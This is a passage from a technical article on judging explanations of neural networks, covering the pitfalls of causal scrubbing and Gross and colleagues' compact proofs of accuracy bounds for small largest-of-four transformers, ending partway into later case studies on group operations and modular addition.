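Causal scrubbing can improve a network's performance as well as lower it, and a gain in one place can hide a mistake in the hypothesis elsewhere. A test without such gains would avoid this problem, because any mistake would reduce performance.

An incomplete hypothesis can get a perfect score when some of the parts it leaves out are inhibitory, meaning they push against the right answer. Suppose a network's average margin in favour of the right answer is 2, made up of 2 from a main head, 1 from a helper head and −1 from an inhibitory head. If the hypothesis is that only the main head matters, the other two are resampled. Their contributions are then unrelated to the right answer, so they average to zero over many inputs. The average margin is still 2, and the hypothesis recovers 100% despite missing two of the three heads.

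Scrubbing can also lower the error by separating errors that occur together. Suppose two parts of the network add the same noise n, which is +1 or −1, so the total error is 2n and the squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis allows the two parts to take their noise from different inputs, the errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error drops to 2. Redwood Research compares this to averaging two independent samples, which always reduces variance. This improvement can hide the increase in error from leaving something useful out of the hypothesis.

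In the parenthesis checker, the score rose from 77% to 81% when the team split the input to the order-checking head into two terms and sampled them separately, and to 84% with four terms. This happened even though these hypotheses were more specific and should have been harder to satisfy, because mixing terms from several strings diluted stray signs of imbalance that a single string would have kept. The team didn't regard the gains as legitimate, since a hypothesis that permits separate sampling also permits sampling the terms together, and that experiment had already given 77%.

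A false hypothesis can even bring in information that the network lacks. In an example from Redwood Research, the model sees a number and is asked for the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0 in both modes. The model's best policy is therefore to guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points across the two modes.

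Now suppose someone proposes that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing then replaces each hard input with another input drawn from those with the same supposed answer. Half of these are hard inputs, on which the model says "I don't know". The other half are easy inputs on which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the original input, so the scrubbed model scores 10 points. The average score in hard mode rises from 0 to 5. In easy mode it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the guesses turn into "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed model scores about 2.6, roughly ten times the real model's score.

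Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. As a remedy, it proposes an adversary who can edit the hypothesis to try to change the score.

### Cancellation between inputs

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small hand-written programs whose correct explanations they already knew. The method worked well on the simplest program, which added four digits in a fixed order. They wrote 24 hypotheses for it, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss grew as more of the steps in the hypothesis were wrong.

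They then built a program that takes two bits and always returns the first. The correct label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so the program is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing may replace any input with another that has the same second bit, which in effect randomises the first. The scrubbed program is still right half the time. Its measured loss was 0.51, against 0.50 for the original, and they attribute the difference to sampling noise.

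This example is weaker than it looks, because random labels also have a loss of 0.50. The formula for performance recovered then divides zero by zero. Their other example doesn't have this problem. A program adds up a list whose last element is +1 or −1, but always returns 2 too much, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. Resampling that element has three possible effects:

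- In a quarter of cases −1 replaces +1, and the answer becomes exactly right.
- In a quarter of cases +1 replaces −1, and the answer is off by 4.
- In the remaining half the element keeps its value, and the answer is still off by 2.

The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This result depends on the choice of loss, since with squared error the average would rise from 4 to 6 and reveal the mistake.

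The three-number example has the same weakness. Suppose A really checks whether the first number is above 4, so the network is wrong about (4, 1, 2). The false hypothesis that A checks for numbers above 3 allows a swap between 4 and 5. Scrubbing then sometimes corrects the answer for (4, 1, 2) and sometimes spoils the one for (5, 1, 2). If the numbers are drawn uniformly and independently, the two effects cancel exactly and the average loss doesn't change. Scheurer and colleagues point out that this kind of cancellation requires a network that makes mistakes, since scrubbing can't improve a network with no errors. They recommend being cautious with models that do poorly on the task and looking at the loss on individual inputs.

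Scheurer and colleagues also looked at hypotheses that give the right output by the wrong method. In their example, a program compared two numbers between 1 and 9 in one way and the hypothesis described another, but the hypothesis still had a loss of 0. A commenter noticed that the two methods give the same answer only if both numbers have the same sign, which was always true in the test data. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it."

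Several readers asked why the method doesn't compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's, which would expose the program that returns the wrong bit. Redwood Research answered that the original outputs contain noise that researchers don't want to have to explain. For example, some networks store two quantities in one neuron, which then interfere with each other. Resampling the interference moves the errors to different inputs but keeps their average size, so a researcher can explain the loss without explaining each error. One critic objected that a mechanism that looks like harmless noise on the test data may be crucial on other data.

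### The dispute over the percentages

It is hard to tell whether a causal scrubbing score of 35% or 72% is good. Shlegeris wrote a few months after publication that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. He described the test as measuring how good the model would be if it relied on no correlations in the input except those named in the explanation. He couldn't say whether a middling score meant that the explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct.

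The score is hard to interpret partly because it depends on the choice of baseline. In the parenthesis experiment, only 26% of the strings were balanced. A rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of about 0.57, which is better than the 1.22 of the scrubbed network with the most detailed hypothesis. The scores would be very different if this constant guess replaced shuffled answers as the zero point.

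| Hypothesis | Score from shuffled answers | Score from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and order | 88% | about 8% |
| Totals, order and opening parenthesis | 93% | about 47% |
| Full detailed account | 72% | about −113% |

The team conceded that it should have included the comparison with a constant guess, but still thought the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network keeps the real network's confidence, so it incurs a high loss when it is wrong, while a less confident constant guess does not. The team expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to suit the dataset would make it perform much better than the constant guess. Another participant replied that nobody outside the project should be expected to care about worse-than-constant numbers without very extensive justification.

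In a comment on Scheurer and colleagues' post, Shlegeris proposed treating causal scrubbing as a test of a prediction. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis should predict that making all the swaps it permits won't change the average output. If that prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but if it succeeds, the hypothesis may still be false, because false hypotheses can make true predictions. Shlegeris had little sympathy for the complaint that causal scrubbing is too strict a test for a circuit, since he couldn't see how a true hypothesis would fail it, but he was unsure how much a middling score should count against a hypothesis.

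He wanted to judge partial explanations by how useful they are. Researchers could search for high-scoring explanations, then check whether those explanations help with something else, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing between two mechanisms it might be using. He compared this to training language models, where developers optimise the loss on web text but judge the model by what it can do.

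In a later review of Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one by a large margin. But he thought the method's main contribution had been negative, because it had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described and had helped lead his group to abandon interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, so measuring faithfulness seemed less important to him.

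One participant agreed that the work was sound and the metric reasonable, but said the work had led to at least some follow-ups or uses. Another thought Shlegeris's doubts were about explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion on whether researchers could find unlabelled circuits that help with practical tasks.

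## Proofs that set the unexplained parts to their worst values

A false explanation can pass causal scrubbing because some of the swaps help the network and hide the damage that others do. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to their worst values, so those parts can never help. If the network still gives the right answers, that proves it will do so whatever values those parts take.

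In the example with a main head, a helper head and an inhibitory head, resampling gave a perfect score to the explanation that only the main head matters. Suppose each of the other two heads can contribute anything from −1 to 1. Pessimal ablation sets both to −1, which cancels the main head's margin of 2, so the explanation does not guarantee a right answer.

### A theorem in two parts

Every theorem that Gross and colleagues prove is a lower bound on accuracy of the form E[f(x)] ≥ b. The proof has two parts:

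- C is a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is a general argument that, for any weights a network of this design could have, the number C returns is no higher than the network's true score.

Running C on the weights of a particular network gives b. Q is ordinary mathematics, written once and reused for every network of the same design, so it adds a fixed amount to the length of the proof. The record of running C grows with the network and the task, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations that C needs. In slides about the work, they describe a proof as a "sound computation of worst-case error."

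If C always returns 0, the proof takes almost no computation and the bound is vacuous. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every input and returns the average, so the bound equals the true accuracy and Q is trivial, because both sides of the inequality are the same number. Someone with no understanding of the network can also run it on half of the inputs and count the other half as wrong, which guarantees about half of the accuracy with half of the computation. A compact proof should do much better than that, and it has to if the task has many inputs. For a version of the largest-number task with 20 numbers instead of four, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

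*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of what makes an explanation of a network good, describes C as a verifier that takes both the weights and the explanation as inputs. But the theorem doesn't depend on the explanation being true, because Q has to hold for any weights, including those of a network that works in a completely different way. The researcher uses the explanation only to decide which details C can skip. If the explanation is wrong, C skips something important and returns a low number, but that number is still a valid bound.

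These proofs have one small gap, because Q is about exact real numbers but the computer that runs C rounds its results. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but they leave that to future work.

### Why the worst value gives a bound

To avoid running the network on every input, a researcher has to cover many inputs with one calculation. Suppose the network answers correctly exactly when e + r is positive, where e is the explained part and r is the remainder. In a group of ten equally likely inputs, e is always 1, while r is −3 on one input and 1/3 on the other nine, so the true accuracy is 90%.

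- Replacing r with its mean, which is 0, makes the total 1 and the apparent accuracy 100%.
- Replacing r with its worst value, −3, makes the total −2 and the guaranteed accuracy 0%.

The first figure is wrong, and the second is true but useless. Setting r to its worst value can only cause the second kind of failure, because if e + r is positive when r is at its lowest possible value, it is positive for every value r takes. Setting r to its mean gives no such guarantee, because r is below its mean on some inputs unless it never varies.

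Resampling doesn't give a guarantee either. In this example it gives the correct 90%, but only because e is the same on every input. If e were instead 4 on the nine inputs where r is 1/3, the true accuracy would still be 90%, but resampling would give 99%, because a remainder of −3 causes an error only when it is assigned to the one input where e is 1.

In this second version, a researcher can tighten the bound by putting the nine inputs with e = 4 in their own group. These all pass even with the worst remainder, because 4 − 3 is positive. Only the tenth input fails, so the guarantee rises from 0% to 90%, which is the true accuracy. Finer groups generally give tighter bounds but need more calculation. Knowing how the network works helps a researcher choose groups that are large but still uniform in the ways that affect the bound.

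The range of the remainder needs its own proof. If a researcher tested only the nine ordinary inputs, the lowest remainder would be 1/3, and a calculation based on it would wrongly certify the tenth input too. Gross and colleagues therefore work out every range from the network's weights. A simple case is the head's output, which is a weighted average of four terms, one for each position in the sequence. The averaging weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the average can't be lower than the smallest term or higher than the largest. This holds for every input and can be known without running the network.

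The range from the smallest term to the largest includes cases that never happen, such as the head giving all its attention to the most harmful position. Using this range is therefore a relaxation, which replaces the real problem with one that takes less computation to check and whose worst case is at least as bad. A relaxation is valid if every real input has a stand-in on which the network does no better than on the real input. However, the network may fail on a stand-in that doesn't correspond to any real input, which lowers the bound without revealing an actual mistake.

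A relaxation that allows too many possibilities gives a useless bound. The weighted-average argument, applied to the whole head, allows a head that ignores the largest number and would therefore get every answer wrong. Gross and colleagues note that this guarantees only 0% accuracy. Any useful proof has to use some information about where this particular head attends.

### Two circuits in the largest-of-four models

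Gross and colleagues tried this on their 151 largest-of-four models. Each model trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, and training took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. They chose such a simple task because formal verification takes a lot of effort even for conventional software, and they first wanted to find out whether anyone could reason about a network's behaviour with less computation than running it on every possible input.

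With a single head and no MLP layers, the calculation splits into a few tables. The QK (query-key) circuit determines how strongly the head attends to each number. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head adds to the logits when it attends to a number. If the head copies well, attending to a 50 should raise the logit for 50 more than any other. So in a 64-by-64 table with a row for each number attended to and a column for each possible answer, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal.

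The rest of the model consists of three smaller effects. The head attends slightly more to some positions than to others, each position adds a little to the logits regardless of the number there, and the direct path adds a small amount that depends only on the last number.

In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the margins explain which sequences are hard. The attention score rises by about 1.2 each time the number increases by one, so after the softmax the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a 50 as to a 49. For nearly all sequences, attending to the largest number puts the right answer at least 7 ahead of any other. A smaller number can add up to about 43 to a wrong answer's lead over the right one, before accounting for how little attention that number gets.

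| Gap between the largest number and a smaller one | Worst harm from the smaller number, relative to the attention on the largest |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 1.1 |
| 4 | about 0.3 |

When the gap is 1, the worst case outweighs the lead of 7, so a proof has to include what the smaller number actually contributes. The details of that contribution hardly matter when the gap is 4, and assuming the worst about them weakens the proof only slightly.

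### The cubic proof

The computation needed for their first shortcut grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which is 64 here. The shortcut uses only a little understanding of the model, namely the split into tables and the fact that the outcome depends mainly on the largest number, the last number and the numbers competing with the largest for attention.

The proof reduces all 16,777,216 sequences to a much shorter list of simple ones. It works as follows.

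1. Replace what each position adds to the logits with its worst case. The head's attention spreads over the four positions, so their total effect can't exceed that of the most harmful position.
2. Assume the worst order. The last number has to stay where it is, because the model gives its answer from that position, but the other three could come in any order. Gross and colleagues prove that, in the worst order, equal numbers end up next to each other once the positions are ranked by how much attention they attract. This leaves two arrangements to check, one with the largest number in the most favoured positions and one with it in the least favoured.
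3. Replace mixtures with repeats. Consider the sequence (10, 20, 50, 30), where the correct answer is 50. The head's contribution to the lead of any wrong answer on this sequence lies between its contributions on (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If 50 wins on both of these even after the first two steps, it also wins on the mixture.
4. Count the sequences that the first three steps cover, and treat every other sequence as wrong.

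Because of the third step, only sequences with at most three different numbers need checking. Gross and colleagues call these pure sequences. Each is determined by its largest number, its last number, a third number and how many times the third number appears. For sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 179,000 such combinations, roughly 1% of the number of possible sequences.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose the largest number is 50, the last number is 30, and two of the other three positions hold numbers below 50. There are 3 ways to choose those two positions and 50 × 50 ways to fill them, which gives 7,500 sequences. If the model passes the check for 48 of the 50 possible smaller numbers, the proof covers the 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 sequences that use only those 48. It counts the other 588 as wrong, even though the model may get most of them right.

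Averaged over the 151 models, this proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9%.

The second and third steps are unusual pessimal ablations because Gross and colleagues replace details of the input, such as the order of the numbers, with their worst possible values, rather than replacing a component's output. They treat those details as part of the unexplained remainder, as does an explanation that the head attends to large numbers wherever they are.

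### Assuming the worst about whole ranges of numbers

A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't check the largest number, the last number and a third number together. Gross and colleagues instead have C check two at a time, and the explanation of the head starts to matter at this step.

They choose a gap for each combination of the largest number, the last number and the count of smaller ones. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is 4, they treat all numbers up to 46 as one group. They then imagine a single number that attracts as much attention as any number in the group and adds as much to a wrong answer as any of them. There may be no such number, since the one that attracts the most attention may not be the one that adds the most to a wrong answer. But if the model gets the answer right with this imaginary number, it gets it right with every real number from 0 to 46.

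The proof does not cover sequences that contain a number inside the gap, such as a 48 alongside the 50. In the closely studied model, the gaps were usually between 1 and 5, and the proof left out about 6.9% of all sequences.

Finding the best gaps can take longer than running the brute-force proof. Gross and colleagues don't count that time because they measure a proof's length by the work needed to check it, and a reader checking the proof needs only the finished table of gaps and the calculation showing that they work. The search time would still matter to anyone hoping to use the method on a larger network.

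### The mean+diff trick

Considering two variables at a time creates a new kind of error. The direct path depends on the last number and the wrong answer, while the copying term depends on the largest number and the same wrong answer. If C finds the worst case for each term separately, it may pick a different wrong answer for each. The total then describes a failure that can't occur, because both terms must refer to the same wrong answer.

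In general, suppose the quantity of interest is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and a proof needs its minimum without going through every combination of x, y and z. The obvious method adds the two separate minima, which is a valid lower bound. To see how bad it can be, let

f(x, y) = k(y) + a small error, and g(y, z) = −k(y) + another small error,

where k(y) ranges from 0 to 10 and each error stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The two k(y) terms cancel, so the sum is never below −0.2. The separate minima are −0.1 for f and −10.1 for g, so the obvious method gives −10.2. Almost all of this comes from using y in one place as if k(y) were 0 and in the other as if it were 10.

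Gross and colleagues fix this with what they call the mean+diff trick. They average f over x, which leaves a quantity that depends only on y, and move that average from f to g:

minimum of f + g ≥ minimum of (g + average of f) + minimum of (f − average of f).

In the example, the average of f is within 0.1 of k(y). Adding this average to g cancels the large term and leaves values of at least −0.2, and subtracting it from f also leaves values of at least −0.2. The new bound is therefore −0.4, while the true minimum is at least −0.2. With 64 possible values for each variable, the calculation needs two tables of 4,096 entries each, compared with 262,144 cases for checking every combination of x, y and z.

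Like mean ablation, this trick starts by replacing a varying part with its average. Mean ablation then measures the result, but Gross and colleagues also subtract the most harm that deviations from the average could do, which makes the final number a bound. If the deviations are small, this correction lowers the bound only slightly. If they are large, the trick can give a worse bound than the obvious method, but both bounds are valid, so a researcher can use the higher one.

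The average works well in these models because the direct path is nearly the same whatever the last number is. The path pushes mildly towards large answers, which makes sense because the largest of four random numbers is usually large. Any other summary that depends only on y would also give a valid bound. Some of the strategies use the strongest pattern in the table instead of its average.

Without the mean+diff trick, the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. The network, its unexplained parts and the amount of computation are practically the same in both cases, so the drop comes from allowing worst-case combinations of values that can't occur together.

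### What each proof guarantees

Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each model. One is brute force, one is the cubic proof, and the other 100 are variations on the sub-cubic proof. Each variation combines one of five ways of bounding the direct path with one of ten ways of bounding the error in the attention table, and either uses or omits the mean+diff trick when putting the pieces together.

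In the table below, v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is how many numbers are in the sequence and d is the width of the model (32). The formulas show how the amount of computation grows, up to constant factors. The operation counts are estimates for the version with five numbers.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Guaranteed accuracy, four numbers | Guaranteed accuracy, five numbers | Operations, five numbers |
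|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) × k × d | 0.9992 | 0.9990 (estimated by sampling) | 2^54 |
| Cubic | v³ × k² | 0.9531 | 0.941 | 2^26 |
| Sub-cubic | v² × k² + v² × d | 0.702 | 0.705 | 2^22 |
| Sub-cubic, no mean+diff | v² × k² + v² × d | 0.349 | 0.405 | 2^22 |
| Quadratic attention | v² × k² + v × d + v² × d | 0.316 | 0.354 | 2^21 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v² × k² + v × d + v² × d | 0.283 | 0.335 | 2^21 |

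A blog post accompanying the paper gives some higher figures from an earlier version, including 0.9845 for the cubic proof and 0.832 for the sub-cubic one.

The cubic proof has by far the best tradeoff between computation and guaranteed accuracy. On sequences of five numbers, it takes about 270 million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is about six percentage points lower. On longer sequences, it still guarantees 91.4% with ten numbers and 88.4% with 20, in under two minutes. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about a quarter, and halving the computation after that removes over half of what is left.

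The last two rows are "quadratic" in a limited sense. In these proofs, C handles the error in the attention table, or in both that table and the direct path, using computation proportional to the number of weights involved. It writes each table as a simple pattern plus an error, then calculates the pattern exactly and uses the worst-case value for the error. For attention, the pattern is the single rising curve.

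This lowers the guarantee only slightly as long as C can multiply some of the model's matrices together before bounding the error. The guarantee was 66% with the attention table treated this way, 63% with the direct path, and 60% with both. The drop to around 30% comes from bounding the attention error without multiplying the matrices first, because the worst-case errors then compound from one matrix to the next.

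Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV circuit with less computation, so they had to multiply it out in full in every proof. This is why v² × d remains in the last two rows of the table. They could describe what the circuit does, but they didn't know how the head's weights copy 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions, and they attribute the lack of a shortcut to this.

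### Counting what an explanation leaves to be checked

To compare how much understanding different proofs use, Gross and colleagues define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. Each part of the calculation that the proof treats as a black box adds to this total the number of values needed to write it out as a table. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers adds 128.

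The brute-force proof treats the whole network as a black box. The network takes any of 64⁴ sequences and returns 64 logits, so the proof's unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵, or about 1.1 billion. The two quadratic proofs leave about 4,000 and 8,000 dimensions unexplained. Across the strategies, proofs that left less unexplained also tended to be shorter, though Gross and colleagues call this correlation only suggestive.

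Unexplained dimensionality measures how much structure a proof uses, regardless of how accurately that structure describes the network. A proof that assumes an entirely wrong pattern could have a low unexplained dimensionality, but the mistake would make its bound worse. Causal scrubbing does not separately reward detail, whereas here a more detailed explanation can allow a shorter proof even if the bound gets worse.

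Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. They compared their 151 models, which differ in how closely the attention table follows a single curve. They measured this closeness as the ratio of the main pattern's strength to that of the next strongest, which averaged 620 with a standard deviation of 130. For each kind of proof that relies on the single curve, models with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds.

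The clearest trend came from the strategy that bounds the attention error by the strength of its strongest pattern. The fitted line was

guaranteed accuracy ÷ true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio.

A model one standard deviation above the average would therefore have a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher, relative to its true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models, and for 22% to 42% in the versions with more numbers or more tokens. This is decent evidence that an explanation's accuracy affects the bound, but it comes from near-identical copies of one small model and concerns only one of the explanation's claims.

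Within each type of proof, better understanding improves the bound, but across the whole set, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. In their slides, Gross and colleagues argue that this happens because proofs using more understanding are also much shorter, and shortening a proof loses information unless the network happens to compress perfectly. Comparing different types of proof therefore mixes the effect of understanding with the much larger effect of length.

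### Using a proof to grade an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. The bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a brute-force proof gives a perfect bound without using any explanation, and a proof that returns a bound of 0 is as short as possible. An explanation therefore gets credit only if its proof gives a better bound than other proofs of similar length.

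Gross and colleagues go further and treat a loose bound as a sign of gaps in understanding. They think it is hard to prove things about larger networks because those networks are hard to understand. Some of their results fit this view well. The OV circuit is the part they understood least and the part whose proof they couldn't shorten.

A bound also depends on how skilfully someone wrote the proof. The mean+diff trick doubled the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof without adding any new fact about what the network does. A researcher who had found only the crude limit on the direct path, which guaranteed almost nothing, might have concluded that the explanation was worthless. So although a good bound from a short proof is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real, a poor bound may only mean that nobody has found the right proof yet.

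The proofs can also reveal something about the network by showing which shortcuts are harmless. Replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct path hardly depends on the last number. If averaging over the last number improves the bound, there must be a common pattern that the averaging removes. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no new kind of insight into these models, which they had already studied by ordinary means.

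Gross and colleagues use what they have learned about the trained weights to prove a statement about the average over all inputs. Most earlier work on verifying neural networks mainly proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer, and it usually relies only on the network's architecture. Gross and colleagues expect their method to extend to other input distributions, to the loss in place of accuracy, and to upper bounds, but they leave open whether it can scale to large networks. Researchers have since tried it on other toy networks.

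## How small unexplained errors add up, and the case for treating them as random

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1, and the network answers correctly as long as their total stays above −5. In the worst case every term is negative and the total is −10, so a worst-case bound can't guarantee a correct answer. But if the signs are independent and equally likely, most of the terms cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The chance that it falls to −5 or below is then about three in ten million.

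The sum of n errors of equal size is n times the size of one if they all have the same sign, and about √n times if their signs are independent. The worst case is therefore about √n times larger than the independent case, and this gap grows with the number of unexplained terms even if each stays small. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error and regard it as a key obstacle to proving things about networks. An error is structureless if nobody has found a pattern in it, so there is no short argument for how its parts combine.

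### Five bounds on one small error

The problem is easiest to see in the attention table of the largest-of-four models, which is the product of four learned matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, two from each outer matrix and one from each inner matrix. Multiplying out the pieces gives 36 products. Thirty-five of these are quick to compute exactly because each contains at least one simple pattern. The last, the product of the four leftover matrices, is a 64-by-64 table of errors.

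Attention depends only on the differences between entries in the same row, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output. The relevant measure of error is therefore the largest difference between two entries in any row of the error table, which is just under 1.85 in the closely studied model. The attention table rises by about 7 each time the number increases by one (1.2 in the attention score, after the head divides by √32). The error is at most about a quarter of one step, so it does little harm.

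Finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound this value with less computation. As before, v is the number of possible tokens (64) and d is the model's width (32).

| Calculation | Cost grows as | Limit on the largest row difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers (true value) | v² × d | 1.85 |
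| Multiply down to two matrices, then apply the max row-diff trick | v × d² | 7.94 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | v × d² | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | v × d² | 43 |
| Max row-diff trick at every multiplication | v × d | 97 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | v × d | 2,732 |

The max row-diff trick bounds the largest difference between two entries in the same row of a matrix product AB. Each row of AB is a sum of the rows of B, weighted by entries of A. The trick multiplies the largest difference within each row of B by the absolute value of that row's weight, then adds the results. Because this drops the signs of the weights, contributions that would cancel are added instead. For example, if a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0), the corresponding row of AB is (0, 0), so its true difference is 0, but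 the trick gives 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6.

Each entry in a product of the leftover matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are of similar size and have random signs, the sum is about √32, or 5.7, times as large as one term, whereas the worst case is 32 times as large. A worst-case bound can therefore overstate the error by a factor of about 5.7 for one multiplication and about 180 for three in a row. The recursive method, which applies the trick at every multiplication, overstated the error by a factor of 52. Applying the trick only once, after multiplying three of the matrices together exactly, overstated it by a factor of about 4.

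The other bounds lose accuracy in the same way. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The difference between two entries in a row is one entry of the matrix's product with a vector that has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference can't exceed √2 times the largest singular value. The whole error table's largest singular value is about 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. The four separate matrices have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30 and give a bound of 43. The bound of 43 would be accurate only if each matrix's output pointed in the direction that the next one stretches most, and in the trained model the directions don't line up.

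The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is quick to calculate and is never smaller than the largest singular value. The whole error table is the product of four matrices, and its norm is about 12, which would give a usable bound of 17. Multiplying the norms of the four separate matrices gives 1,932 instead, and the resulting bound of 2,732 is too large to be useful.

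### What the looser bounds cost in accuracy

A bound on the error table determines how far every smaller number must be below the largest before we can prove that the head attends mostly to the largest. Attention rises by about 7 per step, so a bound of 7.94 requires a gap of at least two steps, which about 94% of sequences have. A bound of 97 requires a gap of at least 14 steps, which only about 40% of sequences have. The Frobenius bound would require a gap of about 390 steps, but the numbers only go up to 63, so it guarantees nothing.

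These figures are upper limits, because the proof must also allow for other errors. The two "quadratic" proofs use the recursive method, which is why they guarantee so little. In the closely studied model, switching to this method for the attention error alone lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%, although that error is actually at most 1.85.

When Gross and colleagues treat the four matrices separately, they call the resulting bound trivial. That is true of the Frobenius bound but too harsh on the recursive method, whose accuracy bound of 29.3% is far better than the roughly 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 numbers.

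### Missing structure or harmless noise

The gap between 1.85 and 97 has two possible causes. The researchers' understanding of the network may be incomplete, and a better account of the four matrices would include a short reason why their errors stay small. Or the errors may be essentially random, and stay small only because random errors tend to cancel. In that case, even a complete explanation of the network would give a loose bound, and we could infer little from the looseness about the explanation's quality.

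Gross and colleagues give some support to both views. They write that they don't understand how the first three matrices combine, and connect this with their inability to find a bound that takes less computation. Finding more structure helped a little, since removing a second pattern from all four matrices lowered the bound from 7.94 to 5.67. But they speculate that in many cases no short, human-readable description explains why random errors fail to build up across a network's layers.

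They tested the second view by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values, drawn either from the matrices' own entries without replacement or from a normal distribution, which closely matches the real entries. They then multiplied the matrices and recorded the largest row difference. Over 100 random samples, it averaged 1.31 in both versions, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the version. The real matrices gave 1.85, about four standard deviations above the random average.

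This test compared the size of the error, not the network's accuracy, and covered only the closely studied model. It shows that the leftovers are not purely random, because their errors reinforce each other slightly. Gross and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. When the largest number is high, the next largest tends to be further below it, so an error in attention does less harm and training does less to remove it. The errors are in fact biggest for high numbers.

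However, the structure they found can't explain why the easily computed bounds are so loose. Shuffling a matrix's entries doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius bound is 2,732 for the shuffled matrices too, although their true row difference is only about 1.31. Even with no pattern left to discover in the shuffled matrices, the bound would still be about 2,000 times too high. A calculation that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for every arrangement of their signs, including those that make the errors reinforce each other. Ruling those out requires looking at how the signs combine, and nobody has found a way to do that here without multiplying at least some of the matrices.

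### Later case studies

Compact proofs for other toy networks help to show how often a better explanation tightens a bound.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case. It studies small networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Its main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two earlier explanations of this kind of network conflicted, and Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. The score the network gives to an answer z for the inputs x and y depends almost entirely on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ is the group's rule and x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x.

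If this were exactly true, the right answer would lead the others by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a single check would settle every case. The proof builds an idealised network with this property, finds its margin, and then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, three times faster than checking every input, but only for 45% of the trained models. Proofs using only the earlier explanations gave no useful bound. Since the networks were of the same kind, the earlier bounds seem to have been loose because the explanations were incomplete, although those attempts may also have needed a cleverer proof.

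The evidence from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, is more mixed. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, meaning that they give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of the network's MLP layer, but had confirmed this only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the layer does it. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the layer approximates an integral:

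∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

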